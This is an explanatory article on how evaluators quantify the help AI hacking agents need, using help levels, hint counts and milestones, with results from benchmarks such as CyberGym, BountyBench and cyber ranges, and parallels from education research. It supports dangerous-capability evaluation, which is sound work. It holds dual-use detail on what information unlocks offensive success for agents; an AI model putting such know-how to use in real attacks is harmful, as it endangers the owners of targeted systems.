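# Quantifying how much help an AI cyber agent received

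## What does it mean to measure the help given to an AI hacking agent?

Evaluators who test the hacking ability of AI systems usually report how often a system completes a task alone. On hard tasks that rate is often zero, sometimes for every system tested. Some evaluators therefore supply part of the solution, such as a hint, a plan or a finished step, and record how much of it the system needs. Help here means task-specific information or choices that the system receives beyond its goal and basic access to the target. AI developers and government institutes run these tests to judge whether a model could carry out an attack and, if it can't, how close it is.

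The system under test is a language-model agent, which *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes as a model combined with scaffolding, software that repeatedly prompts the model and lets it act on an environment. A cyber agent acts mostly through terminal commands. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command, until it finishes or exhausts its budget. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical setup, in which the agent controls a virtual machine that has standard security tools and connects to the target over a private network. The researchers reset both machines after each attempt so that leftover files or passwords cannot make the next one easier.

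### Tasks and how evaluators check them

Most tests use either capture-the-flag tasks or cyber ranges. In a capture-the-flag task (CTF), the agent must exploit a weakness in a target system to recover a hidden string, the flag. A cyber range is an isolated network of machines for testing attacks with many steps. One example is The Last Ones, a simulated company network with a 32-step attack that would take a human about 20 hours, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two newest models solved its hardest range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

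Checking a CTF is simple because the flag either matches or it doesn't. Ranges need more care. *VAST* (Wan, 2026), a collection of generated hacking tasks, relies on the target server rather than the agent's own report to determine whether an attempt succeeded. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) likewise checks the running systems for evidence before accepting a reported success. Many evaluators also record milestones, which are checkable intermediate results such as finding a particular password. Some intermediate results are hard to detect from a log, so OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* (April 2025) leaves several necessary milestones out of its analysis and calls the remainder a rough measure of progress.

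An invented example makes the different measurements easier to compare. Call it the archive task. An agent starts with a login on one machine in a small isolated network, and its goal is to read a protected record stored on another. It must complete five steps in order:

1. find the internal service that leads to the record;
2. recover a credential for that service;
3. log in to the service;
4. gain control of the machine that runs it;
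5. read the record, which contains the flag.

The outline resembles a real range in OpenAI's system card, where an agent starts with a foothold at a small online retailer and works its way to sensitive data in the company's cloud storage. We assume an evaluator can check each of the five steps, so the archive task has five milestones.

### Success rates and the floor

The unaided success rate is the share of attempts an agent completes when given only the goal and basic access. Evaluators estimate it by running the agent repeatedly and averaging the results. Højmark and colleagues point out that if the true rate is p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand success rate therefore needs about a thousand attempts. The AI Security Institute allows up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt at The Last Ones, so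 a thousand attempts could use 100 billion.

A second measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a setting in which an attacker can simply try again. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1−p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k.

If an agent succeeds on 10% of attempts (p = 0.1) and gets twelve attempts (k = 12), the chance that all twelve fail is 0.9^12, or about 28%, so its pass@12 is about 72%. An agent that fails nine times out of ten looks fairly capable on this measure, so a pass@k score means little unless k is reported with it.

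The true p is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, use a different calculation. From n attempts with c successes, they compute the probability that a random selection of k attempts includes at least one success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

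where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose an agent succeeds once in 16 attempts. Twelve attempts picked at random include the successful one three times out of four, so the estimate of pass@12 is 75%. Putting the observed rate of 1/16 into the simple formula would give 54%.

Both calculations return zero for every k when c is zero, so neither is useful in that case. Zero successes is also weak evidence about the true rate. On its retailer range, OpenAI ran 30 trials in each test condition, and no model succeeded unaided. An agent with a true success rate of 5% fails 30 times in a row with probability 0.95^30, or 21%. An agent with a rate of one in a million almost always fails all 30. Thirty failures are therefore less than five times as likely under the lower rate, although the two rates differ by a factor of 50,000. Medical researchers meet the same problem when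 no patient in a small trial has a side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the standard upper limit for the true rate after n trials without an event: 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. For 30 attempts and α = 0.05, the limit is 9.5%, so 30 failures are consistent with any true rate from zero to 9.5%.

Many more attempts narrow the range of plausible success rates but don't eliminate the uncertainty. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) describes a simulated workflow in which the exact chance of success was 1 in 70. None of the 256 runs succeeded, an outcome with a probability of about 2.5%. That result could be compared with the true rate, which isn't available when a real agent is tested on a real cyber range.

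Tasks with many steps produce such zeros easily, because the chances multiply. The probability of completing the archive task by its five steps is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅,

where each factor is the chance of completing a step once the agent has completed the steps before it. An agent with an even chance at every step finishes 3% of the time, and has a 39% chance of recording nothing but failures in 30 attempts. Over 32 steps, even a 90% chance at each leaves only 3.4% at the end.

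This arithmetic gives the agent one try per step, which is harsher than most real tests. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when the agent can retry, and the result depends heavily on how much progress a failure erases. An agent with a 30% chance at each of the five steps finishes 0.24% of the time with one try per step. With 20 tries in total, each at a single step, it finishes about 2.8% of the time if every failure sends it back to the beginning, and about 76% of the time if it keeps the steps it has already completed. The same step rates can therefore go with near-certain failure or probable success, so an evaluator who reports them has to report the retry rule too.

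The floor of a test is the region in which every agent scores zero. Two agents on the floor may be very different. Suppose, with one try per step again, that agent A has a 90% chance at each of four of the archive task's five steps, but only a 1 in 2,000 chance at step 2, recovering the credential. Agent B has a 20% chance at every step. Both finish the task about once in 3,000 attempts, so both will almost certainly score zero in a 30-attempt test.

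Milestones are one remedy. Al-Kaswan and colleagues adopted them because no agent had fully solved any of their ten core challenges in preliminary tests. With milestones, the best model completed 35% of the checkpoints on average. But a milestone score only counts progress up to the first obstacle the agent can't pass, so Agent A would get credit only for step 1. A third agent that matched A on the first two steps but couldn't do the last three would get the same credit. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to give both agents the credential and see how far each one gets.

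Some real agents resemble Agent A. In one of Wan's tasks, three models made a total of 18 attempts and failed every time. Wan then changed the environment to disclose a list of installed software modules, and the models succeeded in all 18 attempts.

### Two designs and four units

An evaluator can set the amount of help in advance and measure how often the agent succeeds. Liu and colleagues use three levels of information. On their multi-machine ranges, the lowest level gives the agent only the address of the entry point, the middle level adds the network's layout, and the highest adds specific known vulnerabilities and hints. The best system they tested, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, solved 31.7% of these tasks in the main test and 46.3% with more concrete hints. OpenAI's system card uses the same design, with hints in one condition and partial solution code in another, to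 examine "how much help the model needs". The approach dates back to at least 2024, when *Cybench* scored agents on CTFs both unguided and with guidance through subtasks. In *AutoPenBench*, also from 2024, an agent solved 21% of tasks by itself and 64% with human assistance.

Alternatively, the evaluator can fix a target success rate, say 50%, and add help until the agent reaches it. The minimum sufficient help is the least help on the chosen scale with which the agent meets the target. On the archive task, the credential raises agent A's success rate from roughly zero to 66%, so one supplied step is enough for a 50% target. Agent B succeeds only 0.16% of the time with the same credential and 20% of the time with the first four steps done for it. No amount of help short of the whole solution gets it to 50%.

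Both designs sample the same curve, which is success as a function of help. Fixing the help needs fewer test conditions, but the chosen levels may all fall where an agent always fails or always succeeds. Fixing the success rate avoids that problem, but the answer depends on the target. Raising the target to 80%, for example, increases the help agent A needs from one supplied step to three. If an evaluator allows a single attempt after each new hint and stops at the first success, a lucky attempt will make the agent seem to need less help than it does.

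Help also needs a unit, and evaluators use four kinds.

- A help level is a position in a fixed order of conditions, each of which discloses more about the task than the one before. Levels give an order without distances, so the step from level 0 to level 1 may be far larger than the step from level 1 to level 2.
- A count is the number of hints an agent received before it succeeded. It gives equal weight to a hint that names a machine and a hint that contains a working command.
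- Bits express help on a logarithmic scale, on which each additional bit stands for another factor of two. Evaluators assign them to an expert's choices among actions that the agent proposed, or to a written hint according to how much it raises the success rate.
- Tokens or steps measure how much of a worked solution the agent received. *PentestEval* (2025) supplies whole steps, giving the agent an expert's output from one stage of an attack and testing it on the next.

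### What does not count as help

An agent can also improve for reasons unrelated to task-specific information, the largest being its computing budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that larger token budgets substantially raised scores on several of them, including the cyber tests. If an evaluator gives an agent both a hint and a longer run, nobody can tell which one produced the success. Evaluators usually hold the budget equal across conditions to avoid this problem. Even then, an agent given the credential in the archive task saves the tokens it would have used looking for it, so part of the hint's measured effect comes from having more budget left for the remaining steps.

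Measuring the effect of a hint requires a separate control for general prompting, because any added text might make an agent more careful or more persistent. Wan ran three models on 30 tasks each, under three prompts and with the same limit of 40 turns. The models solved 12 of 90 with the bare task description and 14 with a generic hint, a difference that chance could easily explain. They solved 76 with a guide to the workflow that the tasks had in common. In this experiment, then, nearly all of the gain came from task-specific content. But Wan's software had added that workflow to the tasks as an extra obstacle, and the guide explained it, so the size of the gain is a poor estimate of how much hints help in general.

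Tools don't count as help either, but some can provide it. Web search is the obvious example, since people publish solutions to many CTFs. OpenAI reported only the CTF results it got without browsing, because a model with web access could look up the answers. Al-Kaswan and colleagues kept the search tool but filtered flags and known solutions out of the results.

Feedback on correctness is a borderline case of help. In the cyber tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the models learned whether they had completed the task but received no signal about partial progress. An agent would learn little from such feedback on the archive task, since a record containing the flag is easy to recognise. But a message after step 2 confirming that the agent had found the right credential would save it from pursuing false leads, and an evaluator should count that message as help.

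## How does success change as the agent is told more?

When an evaluator tests an agent at several fixed levels of help, the levels at which its success rate rises are evidence of what the agent was missing. The strength of that evidence depends on exactly what each level discloses.

### From finding a flaw to reproducing a known one

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, collected 1,507 flaws that developers had already fixed in 188 open-source projects. The agent receives a program's source code from before the fix and has to write an input that crashes the program. The input counts only if it crashes the old version and not the fixed one, which is evidence that it triggers the intended flaw. The benchmark has four levels:

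- Level 0 gives the agent the source code and nothing about the flaw.
- Level 1 adds a short description of the flaw, typically about 24 words, which GPT-4.1 rephrased from the developers' note on the fix.
- Level 2 adds a crash trace, which lists the functions and line numbers the program was executing when a known working input crashed it.
- Level 3 adds the fix itself and the repaired source code.

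To compare the levels, Wang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in OpenHands, an open-source agent program, with a limit of 100 steps per task. The agent reproduced 3.5% of the flaws from the code alone and 9.4% (141 of 1,507) when it also had the description (level 1). Adding the crash trace and the fix raised the rate further. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the newer GPT-5, with extended reasoning, reached 22% at level 1 on a sample of 300 tasks.

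Part of the jump in success from level 0 to level 1 comes from how the task is scored. An agent that has only the code can look for any flaw, but it gets credit for just one. Across all their experiments, Wang and colleagues found 759 inputs that crashed the fixed version of a program. These inputs had exposed either a different flaw or an incomplete fix, and none earned credit. The description added at level 1 helps the agent find the flaw and also tells it which flaw earns credit, but only the first effect is evidence about the agent's skill.

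The level 0 score probably doesn't reflect the model's memory of old flaws, though some may appear in its training data. Of the 142 flaws disclosed after GPT-4.1's training data ended, the agent reproduced 5 from the code alone, which is again 3.5%. With the description, it reproduced 8. That gain of three is too small to show whether descriptions help less when the flaw is new to the model.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws from 25 real systems, each of which earned a bug bounty, a reward that an organisation pays for a report of a security flaw. At the lowest level of information, the agent has the code, any running servers and the logins it needs. The next level adds the class of weakness from a public catalogue, for example a missing check on who may use a record. The third adds the title of the original bug report, which for one task mentions a bug that deletes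 any organisation's project. At the top level, the agent receives the whole report and a script that checks whether its attack worked.

Each agent had up to three attempts per task and stopped at its first success. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks each agent solved.

| Agent | No information | Weakness class | Class and title | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 2 | 3 | 10 | 23 |
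| Codex (o3-high) | 5 | 8 | 19 | 24 |
| Codex (o4-mini) | 2 | 3 | 11 | 13 |
| Custom agent (o3-high) | 0 | 2 | 11 | 15 |
| Custom agent (GPT-4.1) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 22 |
| Custom agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Custom agent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 2 | 4 | 7 | 27 |

An eighth agent, running DeepSeek-R1, solved 1 task with no information and 15 with the full report. For Codex with o3-high, the paper's summary gives 47.5% at the highest information level, or 19 tasks, but its task-by-task results list 24. The custom agents were limited to 50 model calls, but Claude Code and Codex were not, so comparing results within a row is safer than comparing them between rows.

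The seven agents in the table together solved 12 of 280 tasks with no information, 23 with the class, 68 with the title and 140 with the full report. The class alone helped little, and an attacker could do without it. Zhang and colleagues point out that the catalogue has fewer than 1,000 classes, so giving an agent one class after another is like using more computing power. An attacker can't do the same with titles, because somebody has to find a flaw before anyone can write its title.

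If the agent can use the web, the help it gets from the title also includes whatever the title lets it look up. The title for a flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, included the flaw's public identification number. Claude Code used its web tool to open the official page for that number, read how the flaw worked and then solved the task.

Which agent does better also depends on how much the agents are told. Codex with o4-mini solved more than twice as many tasks as the custom GPT-4.1 agent when both had the class and title (11 against 5), but far fewer when both had the full report (13 against 22). An evaluator who tested only one of these levels would not see that the ranking reverses at the other.

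### Knowing where to look and knowing what is wrong

A bug report gives both the location of a flaw and a description of it. Liu and colleagues provide these at separate levels of help for 110 flaws in 15 web applications. At the lowest level, the agent gets only the website's address. The middle level adds the addresses of the vulnerable pages, and the highest adds the type of flaw at each address. Their eight multi-machine ranges use the three levels described earlier, from the entry point alone to specific known flaws.

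Liu and colleagues tested six systems with three attempts at every level. Each attempt was limited to two hours and to 150 steps on a web application or 500 on a range. The table shows the average success rate over the three attempts, which they call "Pass@3 (Avg.)". It is not the chance of at least one success in three. For the ranges, the rate is the share of target machines that the agent took over, and the published percentages fit a total of 41 machines.

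| System | Web: site only | Web: + pages | Web: + flaw types | Range: entry only | Range: + layout | Range: + known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (Codex) | 16.1% | 32.1% | 33.0% | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Claude Code) | 14.5% | 20.6% | 23.9% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.1 (Claude Code) | 8.2% | 14.8% | 14.8% | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (Claude Code) | 8.2% | 14.5% | 20.6% | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
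| Qwen-3.7-Max (Qwen Code) | 12.4% | 21.5% | 20.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 (Kimi Code) | 3.0% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% |

On the web applications, nearly all of the gain comes from the list of pages. The list raised the six systems' scores by an average of 8.9 percentage points, and the flaw types added only 1.1. GPT-5.5's failures fit this pattern, since an agent can't attack a page it never reaches. The model found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the start page, but only 11% of those six away.

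The list of pages also reveals how many flaws there are. At the lowest level, the prompt says that the site may contain any number of flaws. At the middle level, it gives a numbered list with one entry per flaw, so the agent knows how many it still has to find and when it can stop. The agent also knows which flaws the evaluator will credit, which matters because the systems found real flaws outside the list of 110, including a previously unknown one in the image-generation program ComfyUI. The 8.9-point gain reflects all of this information together. A condition that disclosed only the number of flaws would show how much of the gain comes from the count, but the benchmark doesn't have one.

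The ranges have the opposite pattern. Telling agents the network's layout lowered the average score by 0.9 points, and adding the known flaws then raised it by 9.1. A map shows which machines exist, but by Liu and colleagues' count, 113 of the 156 play no part in the intended attack. Agents spent many of their steps on machines that had no weakness. At the highest level, the prompt lists flaws next to the addresses of the machines that have them, so an agent can skip the rest. As on the websites, some of the benefit of being told the flaws may come from knowing where to look.

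*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the two parts more directly by giving help mid-run, and only to agents that need it. The researchers tested five open-source hacking agents, all running Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 known web flaws. The agent first had to identify the flaw by its public identification number. If it failed, the researchers paused the run, put the correct number into the prompt and let the agent try to exploit the flaw.

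The agents identified the flaw in 134 of 250 cases. They exploited it in 91 cases without help and in another 51 after missing the flaw and receiving the correct number. This help raised the total to 142 and the success rate from 36% to 57%. An ordinary test would have recorded those 51 cases as failures.

Two features of the design make the size of this effect uncertain. The first stage required the exact number, so an agent that found the right weakness but misnamed it failed, and some of the 51 may have needed less help than they got. The number is also an unusual hint because it doesn't describe how the flaw works, but a model whose training data covered the flaw can use it to recall the rest. Yu and colleagues suggest that future tests instead disclose the page, the input field and the class of weakness, so that the agent has to work out the attack itself.

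The paper's headline result, a 90% success rate with accurate information about the flaw, is the score of the best of five agents when they also had a collection of templates for working exploits. Together, the five agents succeeded in 188 of 250 cases under this condition, or 75%. The templates added 12 successes for the best agent and 4 for the weakest, even though both ran the same model, so how much an agent gains from a hint also depends on the software around the model.

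### Flat steps and falling scores

An agent that could ignore whatever it didn't need would never do worse with more information. Yet in Liu and colleagues' results, the score falls in five of the 24 steps from one level to the next and stays the same in two. Chance is enough to explain all of these, so they don't show that the extra hints confused the agent.

Kimi-2.6 made three attempts at each of 110 web application flaws, or 330 attempts per condition. It succeeded 40 times when given the list of pages and 33 times when also given the flaw types. If the true success rate were the same in both conditions and each outcome were independent, the two counts would typically differ by about 8, so the drop of 7 could easily be due to chance. Qwen-3.7-Max had 5 fewer successes, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 10.

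Qwen's other scores also show, without any calculation, that the measured effect of a hint depends on which score is used. When Qwen was told the flaw types, its score on a single attempt fell by about half, from 26.4% to 12.7%. Its average over three attempts barely changed, from 21.5% to 20.0%. The share of flaws it found in at least one of the three attempts rose by about a quarter, from 33.6% to 41.8%.

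Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest fall in success, from 15.0% to 10.6% on the ranges when it received the network's layout. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about this size. Even that estimate understates the effect of chance, because an agent often has to take over one machine to reach the next, so a single early failure can put several machines out of reach. The runs with the layout also cost about half as much and took 70 minutes on average instead of 92. The reported rates exclude 12 runs in which the model refused to continue for safety reasons.

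The large gains are harder to put down to chance. GPT-5.5 went from 53 successes to 106 out of 330 when it received the list of pages, about five times the typical chance difference. Its rise on the ranges, from 40 to 57 out of 123, is only a little over twice the typical difference, which would be weak evidence alone. But all six systems improved with each of two hints, the known flaws and the list of pages. If a hint had no effect, all six would improve about once in 64 times. The systems worked on the same tasks, so their results aren't fully independent, but the consistent improvement is still stronger evidence than any single row of the table.

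Telling the agent the network's layout had no clear effect on success, but a real gain of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed, because the chance error is close to two points even when averaged over six systems.

A score can also fall because the task has changed along with the information. The totals in Zhang and colleagues' table never fall as agents are told more, but results on individual tasks sometimes do. Six of the agents had 61 successes between them when given the class and title. When given the full report, which contains far more information, the same agents failed in 23 of those 61 cases. Codex with o4-mini lost 6 of its 11 successes but gained 8 others, so its total still rose.

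Some of the 23 are probably bad luck, since no agent had more than three attempts. But the top level also has a stricter test of success. At the lower levels, an agent can demonstrate a flaw with any script it writes, as long as the demonstration stops working on a repaired version. With the full report, it has to produce one particular effect that the evaluator's script checks for. On a task about zipp, a small Python library for reading zip files, the custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded with no information, and three other agents succeeded with the class and title. With the full report, all eight agents failed. The required effect is a more likely cause than the extra information. Because the top level combines more help with a stricter test, the difference between it and the level below understates how much the report helped.

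Refusals also complicate the curve. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Codex refused 14.1% of the time with o3-high and 11.2% with o4-mini, and a refused task produced no attack to score. Liu and colleagues instead removed refused runs from their rates. Counting refusals as failures measures what an attacker would get from the model as it stands, while removing them comes closer to measuring what the model can do. Either choice is defensible, but a curve is hard to interpret if a more explicit hint also makes the model more likely to refuse.

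*Cybench*, an early comparison of this kind, varied the agents' computing budget as well as the help they received. The guidance was a series of questions about each of the benchmark's 40 tasks, such as which file contains the login details. Unguided agents had 15 steps for the whole task, while guided agents had 5 steps per question. With one attempt per task, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 12.5% to 17.5% with the questions, a difference of two tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 17.5% to 15.0%, a difference of one task.

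### What the curve shows

The archive task from the previous section shows what evaluators hope to learn from a curve and how they can misread it. Suppose an evaluator tests two agents at three levels of help: none, the location of the internal service, and the location plus the credential. Agent A is good at everything except recovering the credential, and agent B is weak at every step. With one try per step, their success rates are as follows.

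| | No help | Location | Location and credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.03% | 0.04% | 73% |
| Agent B | 0.03% | 0.16% | 0.8% |

In 30 attempts at each of the three levels, agent A would probably succeed 0, 0 and about 22 times, and agent B would probably never succeed. A's jump at the third level shows that it needed the information added there. B's scores show only that it still faces at least one obstacle after being given everything in the last level. An evaluator who stopped after giving the agents the location would have seen no difference between them.

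A step in the curve may be flat because the agent can already get the information by itself, as agent A can with the location. It may also be flat because the information is useful but something later in the task still stops the agent. To tell these apart, the evaluator can disclose the later item without the earlier one. Agent A succeeds 66% of the time with the credential alone, so finding the location was not its main problem.

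None of the benchmarks with fixed levels above includes such a test, because each level keeps what the lower levels disclosed. When Liu and colleagues give the agent a list of the known flaws on a range, it already has the network's layout. The gain at that level could come from knowing the flaws alone, or it could depend on having both. If it depends on both, the layout was useful even though success stayed flat at the level that added it.

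### Levels have an order but no distances

Help levels form an ordinal scale, so their numbers give the order of the levels but don't indicate how much success will change from one to the next. In the results above, success on Liu and colleagues' websites rose 8.9 points from level 0 to level 1 but only 1.1 points from level 1 to level 2. On their ranges, it fell 0.9 points over the first step and rose 9.1 points over the second.

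Averages of levels are unreliable because they depend on the numbers used to label the levels. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 3, one agent solves two tasks at levels 0 and 3, and another solves both at level 2. Their averages are 1.5 and 2, so the first agent seems to need less help. If the top level is labeled 6 instead of 3, the order of the levels and the agents' results stay the same, but the averages become 3 and 2, and the second agent seems to need less help.

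Spacing the levels according to how much each one raises success would not repair the scale, because the spacing would be different for every agent. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the step from the title to the full report added 2 tasks for Codex with o4-mini and 20 for the custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The spacing would also depend on whether the rise is measured in points or as a ratio. The description in Wang and colleagues' benchmark added 6 points to GPT-4.1's score, and the known flaws added 14 points to GPT-5.5's score on the ranges, but the description multiplied the score by 2.7 and the known flaws by only 1.4.

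Levels from different benchmarks can't be compared, because Level 2 means a crash trace in one benchmark, a flaw type in another and a list of known flaws on a range. No one has measured the difference in help between the hints and the partial solution code that OpenAI supplied on its retailer range, either.

An ordinal scale can show the least help each system needs to reach a target. If the target is 30% on the ranges, GPT-5.5 needs only the entry point. Claude Opus 4.7 needs the known flaws and barely reaches the target, at 30.1%. The other four systems miss it at every level. This ranks GPT-5.5 first, Claude Opus 4.7 second and the other four in a tie, but it doesn't measure how far apart they are. If the target is 40%, GPT-5.5 needs the known flaws, and the other five systems miss it at every level.

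## How many hints does an agent need before it succeeds?

Help levels are coarse because one level can disclose several facts. An evaluator can instead split the information into separate hints, release them one at a time, and count how many the agent receives before it succeeds. This gives a number rather than a rank, but the count depends heavily on when the evaluator releases each hint.

### Writing the list and releasing the hints

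The evaluator starts by writing an ordered list of hints for each task, usually from the vaguest to the most explicit. It is best to finish the list before watching any runs. Someone who has just seen an agent fail will tend to write a hint that fixes that particular failure, and later agents will then get a list that suits the first one. For the archive task, the list could be:

1. a service on another machine leads to the record;
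2. the address of that service;
3. the name of the file that contains the credential;
4. the credential itself.

The evaluator then chooses a release rule for the hints. The agent might get the next hint after a wrong answer, a fixed amount of time or a number of actions without a new milestone. The run continues until the agent succeeds or runs out of time after the last hint. The evaluator records how many hints the agent received before succeeding, or "more than four" if it never succeeded.

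Teachers sometimes use time to decide when to give the next hint. In an example from eCampusOntario's *System of Least Prompts*, an assistant tells a student which number to turn a dial to, then points to the number if the student is still having trouble after 10 seconds. Ten seconds is plenty of time to turn a dial, but nobody knows beforehand how long an agent needs on a hacking task, so the number of hints it receives depends on the evaluator's guess.

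Suppose an agent can finish the archive task alone in 55 minutes. It finds the service after 25 minutes, recovers the credential after 45 and spends the last ten on the remaining steps. If the evaluator releases a hint every hour, the agent's hint count is zero. If the evaluator releases one every 20 minutes, the agent gets hints at 20 and 40 minutes. The second hint discloses an address the agent already knows by then. If the first hint doesn't speed it up either, the agent still finishes at 55 minutes, but its hint count is two.

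A time limit can turn the same run into a failure. If the evaluator stops every run after 50 minutes, this one counts as a failure with no hints under the hourly rule and a failure with two hints under the 20-minute rule. The second result looks worse, although the agent needed only five more minutes.

An evaluator might tie hints to progress, for example by releasing one after 40 actions without a new milestone, so that an agent still making headway doesn't get help. Counting actions or tokens is also fairer than counting minutes when one model runs faster than another. But the evaluator still has to choose the threshold, and an agent that explores patiently will receive more hints than one that guesses early and happens to be right.

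### One long run or a fresh start

The evaluator can release the hints during a single run or start a new run for each number of hints, first with none, then with one, and so on. A single run costs less and resembles how a person would help a colleague, but it also gives the agent more time to work with each further hint.

A comparison group can separate the effect of a hint from the effect of extra time. Suppose 12 of 30 runs succeed in the hour after the first hint, and 9 of another 30 succeed in the same hour without one. The hint accounts for about three of the 12 successes. A long run can also make a hint look less useful than it is, since an agent that has spent an hour on a false lead may keep following it even after a hint that would have helped a fresh run.

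Fresh starts give every count the same budget and a clean history. They also allow a proper definition of minimum sufficient help as a count, which is the smallest number of hints k at which the success rate reaches the target:

k* = min{k : P(success with the first k hints) ≥ target}.

Accurately measuring how many hints an agent needs takes many runs. Suppose an agent's true success rates with zero to four hints are 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 80%. If the target is a 50% success rate, the agent needs three hints. One evaluator makes a single attempt at each hint count and stops at the first success. Another makes ten attempts at each count and stops when at least five succeed. The table shows how often each evaluator would get the right answer.

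| Procedure | Count too low | Count correct | Count too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each count | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Ten attempts at each count | 18% | 51% | 31% |

The first procedure takes at most five runs and the second up to 50. Even 50 runs give the correct count only about half the time, because the agent's true success rate with three hints is exactly the target, and slight bad luck puts the measured rate below it. A published hint count should therefore come with the number of attempts and the release rule.

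### What education research found

Psychologists counted hints long before anyone tested AI agents. In dynamic assessment, the examiner helps people during a test and measures how much help they need. Campione and Brown (1985), in *Dynamic assessment*, worked on a version with graduated prompts. A student who answers incorrectly gets a prewritten hint, then a more explicit one after each further error. They wanted to predict how much students would learn, which an ordinary test measures only indirectly.

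Feng and Heffernan's *Can We Get Better Assessment From A Tutoring System* reports the main result from this line of work, which is that students' gains in test scores from before teaching to after it had a correlation of 0.60 with the dynamic score and 0.45 with an ordinary ability score. Squaring these correlations shows that the dynamic score accounts for 36% of the variation in learning and the ordinary score for 20%.

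Feng and Heffernan's data came from ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor. When a student has trouble with a problem, the program breaks it into smaller questions and offers hints, usually two to four per question. In earlier work with Koedinger, they found that measures of help predicted students' scores on a state exam better than correctness alone. But the comparison favored the measures of help over an ordinary test, because students had spent extra time working through the hints.

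They therefore compared two ways of using 40 minutes of each student's work. The first counted only time on the main problems and used only the share answered correctly. The second also counted time on smaller questions and hints, so it covered fewer main problems (11 instead of 22 in the first year), but it also used the results on the smaller questions and the number of hints and attempts. For 628 students in 2004–05, the second method accounted for 24.0% of the variation in exam scores and the first for 17.4%. For 764 students the next year, the figures were 42.6% and 37.7%.

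The advantage was smaller when Feng and Heffernan predicted the scores of students whose data they had not used to build the model. The average error fell from 9.01 points to 8.70, a difference that chance could produce about one time in ten. The number of hints also contributed less than the overall result suggests. In the first year, it was the last of four measures to enter the model, and in the second year it didn't enter at all. Success on the smaller questions was one of the two strongest predictors in both years. Milestones are the nearest equivalent of those questions for a hacking agent, so the study supports recording milestones at least as much as counting hints.

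Wang and Heffernan (2011), in *The “Assistance” Model*, tested hint counts more directly. Using data from 200 students aged 12 to 14, they grouped answers by the number of attempts and the share of available hints the student used, then checked how often students in each group got the next question right. The rates for students who had made just one attempt were as follows:

| Hints used on the previous question | Next question correct |
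|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Up to half | 65% |
| More than half, but not all | 63% |
| All | 39% |

More help was associated with worse performance on the next question, as expected if the hint count measures skill. But equal steps in the count did not correspond to equal steps in skill. Performance fell 9 points from no hints to a few, then 2 points at the next step and 23 at the last.

The counts alone predicted the next answer less accurately than two standard models based on correctness. One common measure is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than an incorrect one, where 50% is guessing. Wang and Heffernan's table of counts reached 61%, and the better standard model reached 73%. Adding the counts to that model raised its result by less than half a percentage point, though the improvement was statistically reliable. The comparison was uneven because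 the table contained 12 numbers and used only the previous question, while the standard model had 372 parameters and followed each student's progress on a skill.

These results modestly support using hint counts as predictors, mainly in combination with other measures. They don't apply directly to AI agents, because dynamic assessment was meant to measure what a student may learn from a hint on one problem that helps on the next, and an agent keeps nothing if the evaluator resets it between tasks. The method of checking hint counts against a later outcome does apply to agents, and that outcome could be their unaided success on a separate set of tasks.

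### Hints with a price

Many CTF competitions deduct points from a team's score when it takes a hint. CTFd, a program often used to run these events, lets organisers set the deduction for each hint, so a vague clue might lose a team 50 points and a detailed one 200. Adding up the deductions gives a weighted count of help, in which hints that organisers expect to be more useful count for more. These weights are guesses, since organisers normally set them before anyone has tried the task.

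How many hints a team buys also depends on its confidence. Suppose a challenge is worth 500 points and buying a hint deducts 100. A team that expects a 60% chance of success alone and 90% with the hint should buy it, because its expected score rises from 300 to 350. A team that expects an 80% chance alone should refuse, because its expected score would fall from 400 to 350. If the second team is overconfident, it will buy nothing and fail, and the number of hints it bought will be a poor measure of how much help it needed. Letting an AI agent buy hints would therefore test its judgment as well as its hacking skill.

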